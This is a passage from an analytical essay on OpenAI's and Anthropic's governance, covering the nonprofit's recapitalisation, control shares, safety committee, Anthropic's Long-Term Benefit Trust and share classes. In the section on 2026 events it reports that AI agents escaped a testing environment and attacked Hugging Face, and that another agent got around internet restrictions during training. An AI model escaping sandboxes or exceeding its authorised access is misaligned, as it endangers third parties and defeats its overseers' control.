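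Until November 2023 nobody knew what would happen if the board dismissed the chief executive, and a cautious one had to consider that the dismissal might last. Afterwards the staff knew that they could reverse a dismissal in days, and Microsoft knew what to offer them. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," the philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker. Most of the directors who had been willing to dismiss Altman were also gone, replaced by people he could accept.

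When the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of Novo Nordisk's board in 2025, it probably made its next threat to dismiss directors more credible. A failed attempt makes the next threat less credible, so trustees whose only strong power is dismissal may get just one chance to use it, and they will hesitate to risk it over anything short of a disaster. A second attempt at OpenAI would also put more money at stake than the first, because investors now value the company at about ten times the price in the 2023 share sale, and Brockman's stake alone is worth about $30 billion.

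## OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation

Less than a year after Altman's return, investors began to give OpenAI money on the condition that it change its structure. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and the money could turn into debt if OpenAI did not convert to a for-profit company within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese technology investor SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, half of which depended on OpenAI restructuring by the end of the year. The nonprofit's board still had the legal powers it had used in November 2023, but keeping the old structure would now put billions of dollars of funding at risk.

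### Money with a deadline

If the board had refused to restructure, OpenAI could have owed its October 2024 investors $6.6 billion plus interest and received $20 billion less from SoftBank's round. The directors would then have had to find new investors quickly and explain why the earlier ones wanted their money back.

The deadlines also gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California more leverage over OpenAI. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice, within days of the first funding round. If she or Rob Bonta of California had sued, the case could have lasted beyond the end of 2025, when SoftBank would have been free to invest less. OpenAI therefore had good reason to accept conditions it might otherwise have fought.

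### The plan of December 2024

OpenAI announced its first plan for the conversion on 27 December 2024. The business would become a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations", while the nonprofit would hire staff to pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own shares but have no more power than any other minority shareholder. OpenAI argued that the plan would make the nonprofit one of the best-funded charities in history and let the company raise the capital it needed.

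In January 2025, press reports valued the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and members of two advocacy groups, calculates that this was between 9 and 19 percent of the company, depending on which of two recent valuations is used. In February, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's board rejected the offer, but it made the $30 billion figure much harder to defend, because a charity is supposed to receive fair value for what it gives up.

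Former employees, charities and academics urged the attorneys general to stop the plan. They objected more to the nonprofit losing control of the business than to the price. If that happened, an attorney general could no longer use charity law to supervise the business.

### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). OpenAI (2025) promised that the nonprofit would control the new corporation and be a large shareholder in it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* reports that Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the directors had changed course after hearing from civic leaders and regulators. Jennings's office attributes the change to its own "engagement and prompting" and Bonta's.

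The opponents' Not For Private Gain (2025) told the attorneys general that the new proposal "might be a step in the right direction", but that OpenAI had published too few details to judge it.

Investors accepted the reversal within days. Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us". He also said SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025).

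The December plan would have given up nearly all of the nonprofit's power, but five months later the largest investor was willing to pay without that concession. This is some of the best evidence available on how much control the investors needed. The need for capital therefore explains why OpenAI removed the cap and issued ordinary shares, but not why its leaders first proposed to end the nonprofit's control altogether. They may have misjudged what investors would accept, or wanted more freedom themselves. After November 2023, investors may also have stopped thinking that the nonprofit's control would do them much harm.

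### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with the company's mission. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group at closing, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

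The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. It receives these shares only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it gets more of them the further the price is above that level. OpenAI calls the potential gain "significant additional equity" but has not published the number of shares.

Microsoft extended its access to OpenAI's models, including any human-level system, until 2032, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. It gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, but OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. An independent panel would now have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI. Previously, the nonprofit's board could have declared this on its own.

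The Foundation's control does not depend on its 26 percent. It comes from a separate class of shares, called Class N, which only the Foundation owns. This is the design that Michael Dorff had considered the most durable, because issuing more ordinary shares doesn't weaken it. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between Bonta and OpenAI, sets out what the Class N shares do:

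- The Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or issue more Class N shares.
- With some exceptions, the company also needs approval to create any other shares that can vote in elections of directors.

The Foundation can appoint and remove OpenAI's directors, but only its power to appoint them is exclusive. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites the company's charter, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Transformer incorrectly reported that only the Foundation can remove directors.

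With the stakes held when the conversion closed, removing directors against the Foundation's wishes would have been hard. The other shareholders owned 74 percent, so reaching the required two thirds would have taken about nine tenths of their shares, and they could not have done it without Microsoft. The Foundation would then have chosen the replacements. But shareholders could use repeated removal votes to wear down a board that kept putting the mission ahead of profits, and removing directors would become easier if the Foundation sold many of its ordinary shares.

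The Foundation's directors can also give up the Class N shares. They must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before they agree to a sale of the company, a change of its mission or a reduction in the Foundation's rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal, but the agreement gives him no veto, so he has to sue if he wants to stop the change.

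| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Result of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | It managed the business | None beyond a minority stake | It appoints the directors and can block some decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Artificial general intelligence | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right | No special right |
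| Nonprofit's financial claim | Reportedly about 2 percent, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26 percent, plus the warrant |

The comparison follows *Not For Private Gain*, which judged the result much better than the December plan but worse than the old structure. It also notes that OpenAI was already considering special voting rights for the nonprofit in February 2025, while looking for ways to fend off Musk. If the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company's management, the Class N shares protect that management from large shareholders, much as super-voting shares protect a founder.

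### Who decides on safety

On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This duty is much stricter than the one directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have, but its effect depends heavily on which questions count as safety questions. Releasing a dangerous model clearly counts, but Not For Private Gain criticises the rule for not expressly covering lobbying, where commercial interests could also conflict with the mission.

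The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes before a release or halt it, even if a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions that affect safety. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive all the information its directors get.

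This solves part of the problem that Aghion and Tirole described. Helen Toner learnt of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, whereas Kolter has a contractual right to know about the next release beforehand. But he depends on what the company tells its own board. A board resolution of September 2024 describes the committee's powers in detail, but OpenAI has not published it. Not For Private Gain also doubts that part-time directors can supervise thousands of staff without full-time experts of their own. The memorandum doesn't oblige OpenAI to provide any.

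Bonta also obtained commitments that had little to do with safety. The agreement's first clause keeps both headquarters in California, and the preamble mentions jobs and tax revenue. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California alongside the protection of charitable assets. As in the Hershey case, the official who represented a charity's beneficiaries also bargained for local voters, though here the two aims did not obviously conflict.

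### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said the overlap would "avoid fragmented governance". But the Foundation was supposed to supervise the company, so most of its directors would be supervising themselves. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory", because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The old board did try to impose its judgement in November 2023, but it failed, so the attempt does little to answer his concern.

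The attorneys general required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who served only on its board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions. By then it had added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors therefore also sat on the company's board.

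*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published in October 2026, calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum. The California memorandum can be read as requiring more, because it refers to a "current" director serving only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had also said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to that role. If an existing director had done so and nobody had joined, the overlap between the boards would have fallen from seven in eight to six in eight. Instead, it fell by less, to nine in 11.

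Still, Christiano brings expertise to the Foundation that Toner's board mostly lacked after it lost Sutskever's support. He and Kolter can raise objections without owing any duty to the company's shareholders. They would need four more of the nine directors who sit on both boards to outvote the others.

The same arithmetic applies to the rule on dismissing the chief executive. If the company's board consists of those nine directors, eight are not employees, and a two-thirds vote of them requires six. Three directors could then block Altman's dismissal. The Foundation's board could overcome their opposition by replacing some of the company's directors, but that would usually mean removing its own members from the company's board.

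The memorandum requires yearly training to remind members of both boards to put the mission first. The company's own chief compliance officer gives the training together with outside lawyers.

Directors can also have private interests that neither board's duties remove. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the agreement with California. Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. According to the same source, Altman has more than $2 billion in stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. None of this proves that a contract was bad for OpenAI. Altman reportedly took no shares in OpenAI itself, but that is little evidence about his incentives if he can gain from its choice of suppliers.

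### Whether the nonprofit got a fair price

Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received everything above the cap on investors' returns. Under the new one, it owns about a quarter of a company whose profits have no cap. Which claim is worth more depends on how successful OpenAI becomes and on the total that everyone else could have received under the old caps, a figure OpenAI has never disclosed.

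Suppose that it was $2 trillion, that the nonprofit would have received 2 percent of all payouts until the others reached their limit, that its new stake stays at 26 percent, and that the company's value equals everything it will ever pay its owners. The warrant adds nothing in either case below, because the share price has not risen more than tenfold from its starting level, when the company was valued at $500 billion.

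| Value of the company | Nonprofit's old claim | Foundation's new claim |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new claim is 13 times as large as the old one if OpenAI is worth $500 billion, but less than half as large if it is worth $5 trillion. The two claims are equal if OpenAI is worth about $2.7 trillion, where 74 percent of the company is worth $2 trillion.

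The nonprofit may have lost value in the conversion even though OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, because that price was an average over very different futures. Suppose investors saw a one-in-ten chance that the company would be worth $5 trillion and otherwise expected it to be worth nothing. They would value it at $500 billion. The nonprofit's old claim would have been worth $3 trillion in the successful case, and therefore $300 billion on average. On these assumptions, the nonprofit exchanged a claim worth $300 billion for one worth $130 billion.

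Looser caps would change the result. If other owners could have received up to $4.5 trillion, the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth only $50 billion in the same gamble, and the exchange would have been a bargain for it. The nonprofit would have broken even at a limit of $3.7 trillion. Outsiders can't tell whether the actual limit was higher or lower, particularly if the caps had begun to rise each year.

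Critics believe the nonprofit lost heavily. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to OpenAI's future profits and also gave up much of its valuable control. Transformer reported that he thought a fair exchange would have left it with more than half of the shares. His estimate is quite possible, because the nonprofit's old claim was worth 60 percent of the company in the gamble with a $2 trillion limit.

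OpenAI replies that the charity now has money it can use. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) described "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Executives told the OpenAI Forum, a company event series, that the Foundation could start using its resources immediately. The old claim might have paid nothing for decades, and a charity that wants to prepare society for AI needs money before AI has made its owners rich. In his September *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor had promised that the Foundation's stake would exceed $100 billion.

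This is a good argument for changing the form of the claim, but it doesn't show that 26 percent was the right amount. The nonprofit could have held ordinary shares and also asked for more of them. Its directors took independent financial advice and approved the deal unanimously, and Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the terms. However, all but one of those directors were about to join the board of the company they were negotiating with. Without the advisers' analysis, the public largely has to trust that the price was fair.

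The warrant narrows the gap somewhat. At the end of 2025 the Foundation valued its shares at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing. If those rights are the warrant and the stake was still 26 percent, the Foundation had a claim to about 31 percent of the company's value. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant also rewards speed, because it pays nothing unless the share price rises tenfold by a fixed date. This could create a conflict of interest, because the Foundation also appoints the committee that may have to delay a release.

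### What the Musk verdict decided

Musk's case went to trial in April 2026, and he lost in May because he had brought his claims too late. Most legal claims have a deadline, usually counted from when the person knew, or should have known, about the wrong. With a three-year limit, for example, someone could not sue in 2024 over a wrong he had known about in 2020. OpenAI had announced its for-profit company publicly in 2019, and Altman had sent Musk a draft of the plan beforehand.

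The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman and Brockman had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, or whether they had broken such a promise. It also did not approve the price of the recapitalisation. The attorneys general were not parties to the case and keep their own powers over the Foundation. An appeal would have to deal with the deadline first. If Musk won on that point, he would normally still have to prove the rest of his case.

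The verdict removed a threat to OpenAI that could have unsettled new investors. The trial had also made public much evidence about the founders and the directors' business interests. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that in May the House Oversight Committee opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to look into Altman's dealings before OpenAI sold shares to the public.

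### The Foundation's money and grants

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with assets of about $167 billion, more than any other American charity. Nearly all of this is shares, or rights to shares, in a company that is not yet listed. In December 2026 the New York Times reported these figures from the Foundation's tax filing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reproduces part of that report, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the same breakdown.

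The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, up from $7.6 million the year before. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the risks of AI, but set no date. In March 2026 it pledged to give away at least $1 billion over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

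A billion dollars would make the OpenAI Foundation a major funder, but that is only 0.6 percent of its assets. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5 percent a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the Foundation, but it is exempt because it is not classed as a private foundation. It would need to sell shares to raise such sums. Selling shares does not weaken its Class N rights, so for the first time it can spend a lot of money without losing the power to appoint directors.

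Several of the Foundation's new managers came from the company. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the work on AI resilience, and Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice-president, deals with civil society. Jacob Trefethen, who heads the health programme, came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. In March the board was still looking for an executive director, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Not For Private Gain had warned that a resilience programme close to the company might avoid research that exposed flaws in OpenAI's models. Zaremba knows those models well, but he may find it awkward to fund such research.

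### The safety committee and the events of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. Its wider right to oversee development might have, if the committee had known about the weaknesses in the testing environment. OpenAI says it learnt of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, according to California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

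OpenAI then slowed its own work several times. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent got around internet restrictions during training. According to Reuters, it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

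It is not publicly clear whether the safety committee ordered any of these steps. The reports describe them as decisions by OpenAI, which could mean that management acted alone, at the committee's insistence, or because it expected the committee to insist. The difference matters because managers can end a pause as easily as they began it. If the committee had halted a valuable product against management's wishes, that would be strong evidence that the Foundation's control is real.

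Without waiting for the committee, Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, then sued on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) quotes him blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The suit names both the company and the Foundation as defendants, so California is now suing the charity it relied on a year earlier to keep the company safe.

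Bonta sued under the state's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which apply whether or not a charity controls the company. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to. An OpenAI spokesman replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

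### The plan to list OpenAI's shares

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. Days later, 42 state attorneys general began an inquiry into how the company treated its users, especially children (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). OpenAI later postponed the listing. In November, Brockman said he thought the company would be ready to list in 2027, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Russian site Sostav (*OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*).

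Some of the campaigners who had pressed California to intervene took their concerns to the SEC. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still control the board through its Class N shares. An ordinary investor might see a controller without a financial stake as a risk, but supporters of trustee control would see that separation as its purpose. The present arrangement falls short of that separation, because the Foundation's grants depend on the value of a company that its safety committee may need to restrain.

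A listing would give OpenAI access to many more investors, so it would depend less on any one of them. It would also give OpenAI a public share price, which would fall whenever the committee delayed a product. OpenAI still needs money. EconoTimes reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and that its quarterly performance was almost 20 percent below its projections.

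## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic started in 2021 as a for-profit company with investors and planned to give trustees more power as it grew, whereas OpenAI began as a charity and later took investors' money. Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI. One of them, chief executive Dario Amodei, had written most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

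### The design of 2023

Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Before then, Anthropic turned the committee into a Delaware purpose trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. When its third main funding round closed in 2023, Anthropic created Class T shares, which only the Trust holds.

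The Class T shares at first let the trustees elect and remove one of Anthropic's five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or as the company raised set amounts of money, giving the Trust a majority within four years. Raising money would therefore add to the trustees' power, whereas the theories of finance would predict a reduction. The same amendment also gave investors in that round and later ones a director of their own.

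Anthropic justified the Trust on the grounds that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with the company, but the public, which has no contract with it, can't charge it for the risks it creates. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation did not make its directors answerable to the public, so the company wanted most of them to answer to the trustees as well as to stockholders. It expected the trustees to concern themselves with extreme events rather than everyday decisions, for instance by making sure that managers tested new models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

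The trustees' powers over such events are indirect. They receive advance notice of some important decisions but can't veto them. They may request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, although the company can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data. They also can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to elect directors willing to do it, which could give staff and investors more time to organise against the trustees than OpenAI's staff had in 2023.

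It is also unclear who would make the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit rule giving the board this decision (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). By contrast, OpenAI's safety committee has explicit written authority to halt a release.

### Trustees and their appointments

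Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search:

- Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair
- Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a charity that works on global health
- Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board
- Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, a group of charities

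Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Before electing them, trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, according to Morley and colleagues. The company therefore has some influence over who supervises it, but no veto. Frazier called the reliance on five individuals "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

The Trust has often been short of members. Matheny and Christiano left within its first eight months. It had only three trustees for more than a year, until Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, joined in June 2025. Anthropic (2026) announced on 9 July that the Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. He joined Shah, Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court. The fifth seat was still empty, according to NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman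 Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*.

Only Shah remained of the original five trustees, and none of the four now on the Trust was an AI researcher. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Bernanke may be well placed to judge how AI will affect the economy, but if Anthropic's researchers disagreed about whether a model was safe, the trustees would need outside experts to tell them who was right.

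The Trust was also slow to fill its seats on the company's board. It elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. In the spring of 2026 it elected Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, bringing its directors to four out of seven. This majority met the four-year deadline, but the Trust lost it when Kreps left on 22 May, leaving it with three directors out of six.

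The rule against financial stakes covers the trustees but not the directors they elect. Hastings has 9,410 shares of restricted stock, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A charitable fund he set up also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares when Anthropic listed. The purchase could make him care about the share price, even though it would not enrich him personally.

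### The stockholders' failsafe

Under the 2023 terms, the trustees and the stockholders could agree to change the arrangement. The trustees and the directors could also agree to change it, but only until the Trust had the right to elect most of the board. Without that limit, the trustees could have elected directors who would then vote to give the trustees more power.

Most controversially, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained seats, but Anthropic did not announce the percentages. Critics objected that the Trust might have no real power over investors who could abolish it, and that outsiders couldn't tell how easily investors could do so.

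The percentage of stockholder votes needed to abolish the Trust could decide who controlled the company. In September 2026 each founder held between 3.6 and 3.7 percent of the Class A shares, the company's ordinary voting stock, and together they held about a quarter. If only Class A shares had counted, the other stockholders could have met a two-thirds threshold even if every founder objected, but to reach 80 percent they would have needed the support of at least one founder, and probably more.

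The lawyers replied that the failsafe protects stockholders against the trustees' actions. Anthropic added that the Trust was an experiment and that such a design is rarely right at the first attempt. These are fair reasons to have some check, since trustees who choose their own successors can go wrong and stockholders would bear much of the loss, but they are weaker reasons to keep the threshold secret. Stockholders are also most likely to use a failsafe when the trustees are costing them money, even though the trustees may be doing their job at the time.

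During the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. According to TIME, he told them it could not. His answer had a legal basis, because Anthropic's directors must consider stockholders' interests, while the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had no such duty. But OpenAI's staff and Microsoft forced its directors to give in, and Anthropic's directors could face similar pressure, since its employees also hold shares and its backers include large technology companies.

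### The shares at the listing of November 2026

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June 2026. It began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, after raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. By then it had five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
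| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, and 49.9 percent of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1 percent of general votes, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes only on certain limited matters | No |
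| N | Google, Amazon and other partners, and a public benefit fund | None, with some legal exceptions | Yes |

The founders' company, Founder LLC, gives each founder one vote on how to use the Class F share. Any four of the seven founders can therefore direct 50.1 percent of the general votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* noted. The percentage stays the same however many Class A shares Anthropic issues.

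The founders also vote their own Class A shares, which gave each of them another 1.6 percent of the total after the listing. If they agree, they have about 61 percent of the general votes. Public shareholders can vote, but their votes can change a result only if the founders are divided. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) went further, saying that public shareholders would have "zero voice".

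If the founders can't agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the other shares, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Suppose one founder has left and the other six are split three to three. If the votes from the other shares go 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal, the founders' 50.1 percent is also split 60 to 40, and the proposal passes.

Class F and Class A shareholders together elect the three directors whom the Trust doesn't, so in practice the founders can choose them. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, take two of these seats. The September draft had not yet named the third director, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Trust elects the other four directors, so outside investors no longer fill any seat by themselves.

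The Trust's majority is narrow. If one of its four directors sides with the founders' three, the Trust's side loses four to three. The trustees could remove that director, but probably only after the decision. Mowshowitz also notes that one of the four seats is subject to more complicated rules.

Because the Trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some requirements. Anthropic used an exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee that nominates directors, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Exchange rules normally reserve that role for independent directors.

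### Who can overrule the Trust

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the Trust if they act together, the founders through their Class F share and the employees through their Class E shares. Stokel-Walker likewise reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties. The right to override the trustees has therefore moved away from investors. In 2023 a large enough group of stockholders could override the trustees, but public shareholders now can't outvote the founders or obtain Class E shares.

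Employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If two employees own 100 shares each, and one pledges 80 while the other pledges none, the first has nearly all of their combined votes. This is a clever response to the problem of staff with shares to sell, which OpenAI's board faced in 2023, because it gives the most votes to the employees who have given up the most personal gain.

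Employees who are giving shares to charity may still want a high share price, so that their charities receive more. They also work for the founders, and may trust them more than they trust four or five part-time trustees. If Anthropic's employees sided with management, as OpenAI's did in 2023, the need for their consent would be a small obstacle to founders who wanted to curb the Trust. It would matter more if the founders lost the staff's confidence, because the founders can't remove the trustees' powers alone.

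The trustees can therefore replace most of the board without anyone's approval, as long as they don't turn both the founders and the employees against them. This power may be enough to deal with a reckless chief executive whose colleagues are also worried, but it is much less useful when the founders and staff agree with each other and are wrong.

The charter also provides for the loss of the Class T share. According to KSL, if the share passed to someone with no duty to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. They would then have only the loose duty that directors of any public benefit corporation have.

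### When the founders leave

A founder loses their place in Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Unlike trustees, who may not own a stake in Anthropic, a founder must keep a large one to continue voting the Class F share. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares to charity, which weakens their personal interest in the share price but doesn't remove it.

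The Class F share begins to expire, with a transition period, when no more than two of the seven founders or their successors are left. The arrangement has no end date, so it could outlast all the founders if they find successors. Mowshowitz expects it to end well after the time when Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. In that case, the trustees would have had to share power during the years for which Anthropic created them.

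Class E expires along with Class F, so neither the founders nor the employees would have the shares they need to overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from then on. The board would also divide into three groups, with one group up for election each year. If the three seats outside the Trust's control were in different groups, public shareholders could fill only one of them a year. This would slow down both hostile buyers and ordinary investors with a reasonable complaint.

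### What the trustees are known to have done

The Trust's known acts are appointments of trustees and directors. There is no public record of the trustees changing a decision about a model, a safety policy or a contract. They are supposed to advise Anthropic's managers on critical decisions, so they may have influenced some of those decisions in private. But outsiders can't tell whether the trustees give good advice or always agree with the managers.

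Anthropic has made some commercial sacrifices for the sake of safety. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and, according to its draft prospectus, chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computers for research and safety. The reports describe these as the company's decisions and don't mention the trustees.

The revision of Anthropic's safety policy in February 2026 was the best opportunity to see the Trust at work. The first version, from September 2023, set safety levels for increasingly capable models. The commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes its statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models advanced faster than the safeguards. Employees told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast, as Ulysses had his crew tie him. The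 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what other companies did.

Earlier versions of the policy let the board approve changes in consultation with the Trust, so the trustees should have had a chance to comment. Their advice is not publicly known. They may have agreed, since a company that stops alone could leave the field to less careful rivals. Or they may have objected and lost, because their directors were not yet a majority of the board. Either way, Anthropic weakened its most important safety promise without visible resistance from the body it had created to protect its mission.

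The change became part of wider criticism of Anthropic when the company listed on the stock market. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a statement, "MisAnthropic", accusing the company of backing away from its promises while using its reputation for safety to win over investors and employees. The signatories included Oliver Hart, co-author of the theory of amoral drift. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a reply to another critic in which Dario Amodei listed costly steps such as delaying Mythos and contributing 5 percent of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

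### Why fundraising did not cost the Trust its majority

According to the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026. The trustees had more power over the board by then than when they started. If the need for capital weakens trustees, they should have lost seats as Anthropic raised more.

Investors' eagerness is a convincing reason why the Trust kept its majority in 2026. Anthropic still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, about 93 percent of everything it had raised, and its revenue rose from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A company in that position can turn down an investor who asks for control. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status might lead some investors to discount the shares. The final valuation was below the highest estimates of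 $2 trillion, but growth had also slowed over the summer, so it is hard to say whether governance lowered the price. Eagerness is a weaker explanation for 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion and investors accepted the Trust along with a failsafe and a director of their own.

According to Legal 500, the first draft of the prospectus contained no founder share, and the main source of control was the Trust's right to elect most of the directors. A later draft added a founder share, Class F. Investors had no obvious reason to ask for it, since it takes away their ability to win a vote. If the need for capital had driven the change, it should have given power to investors rather than the founders.

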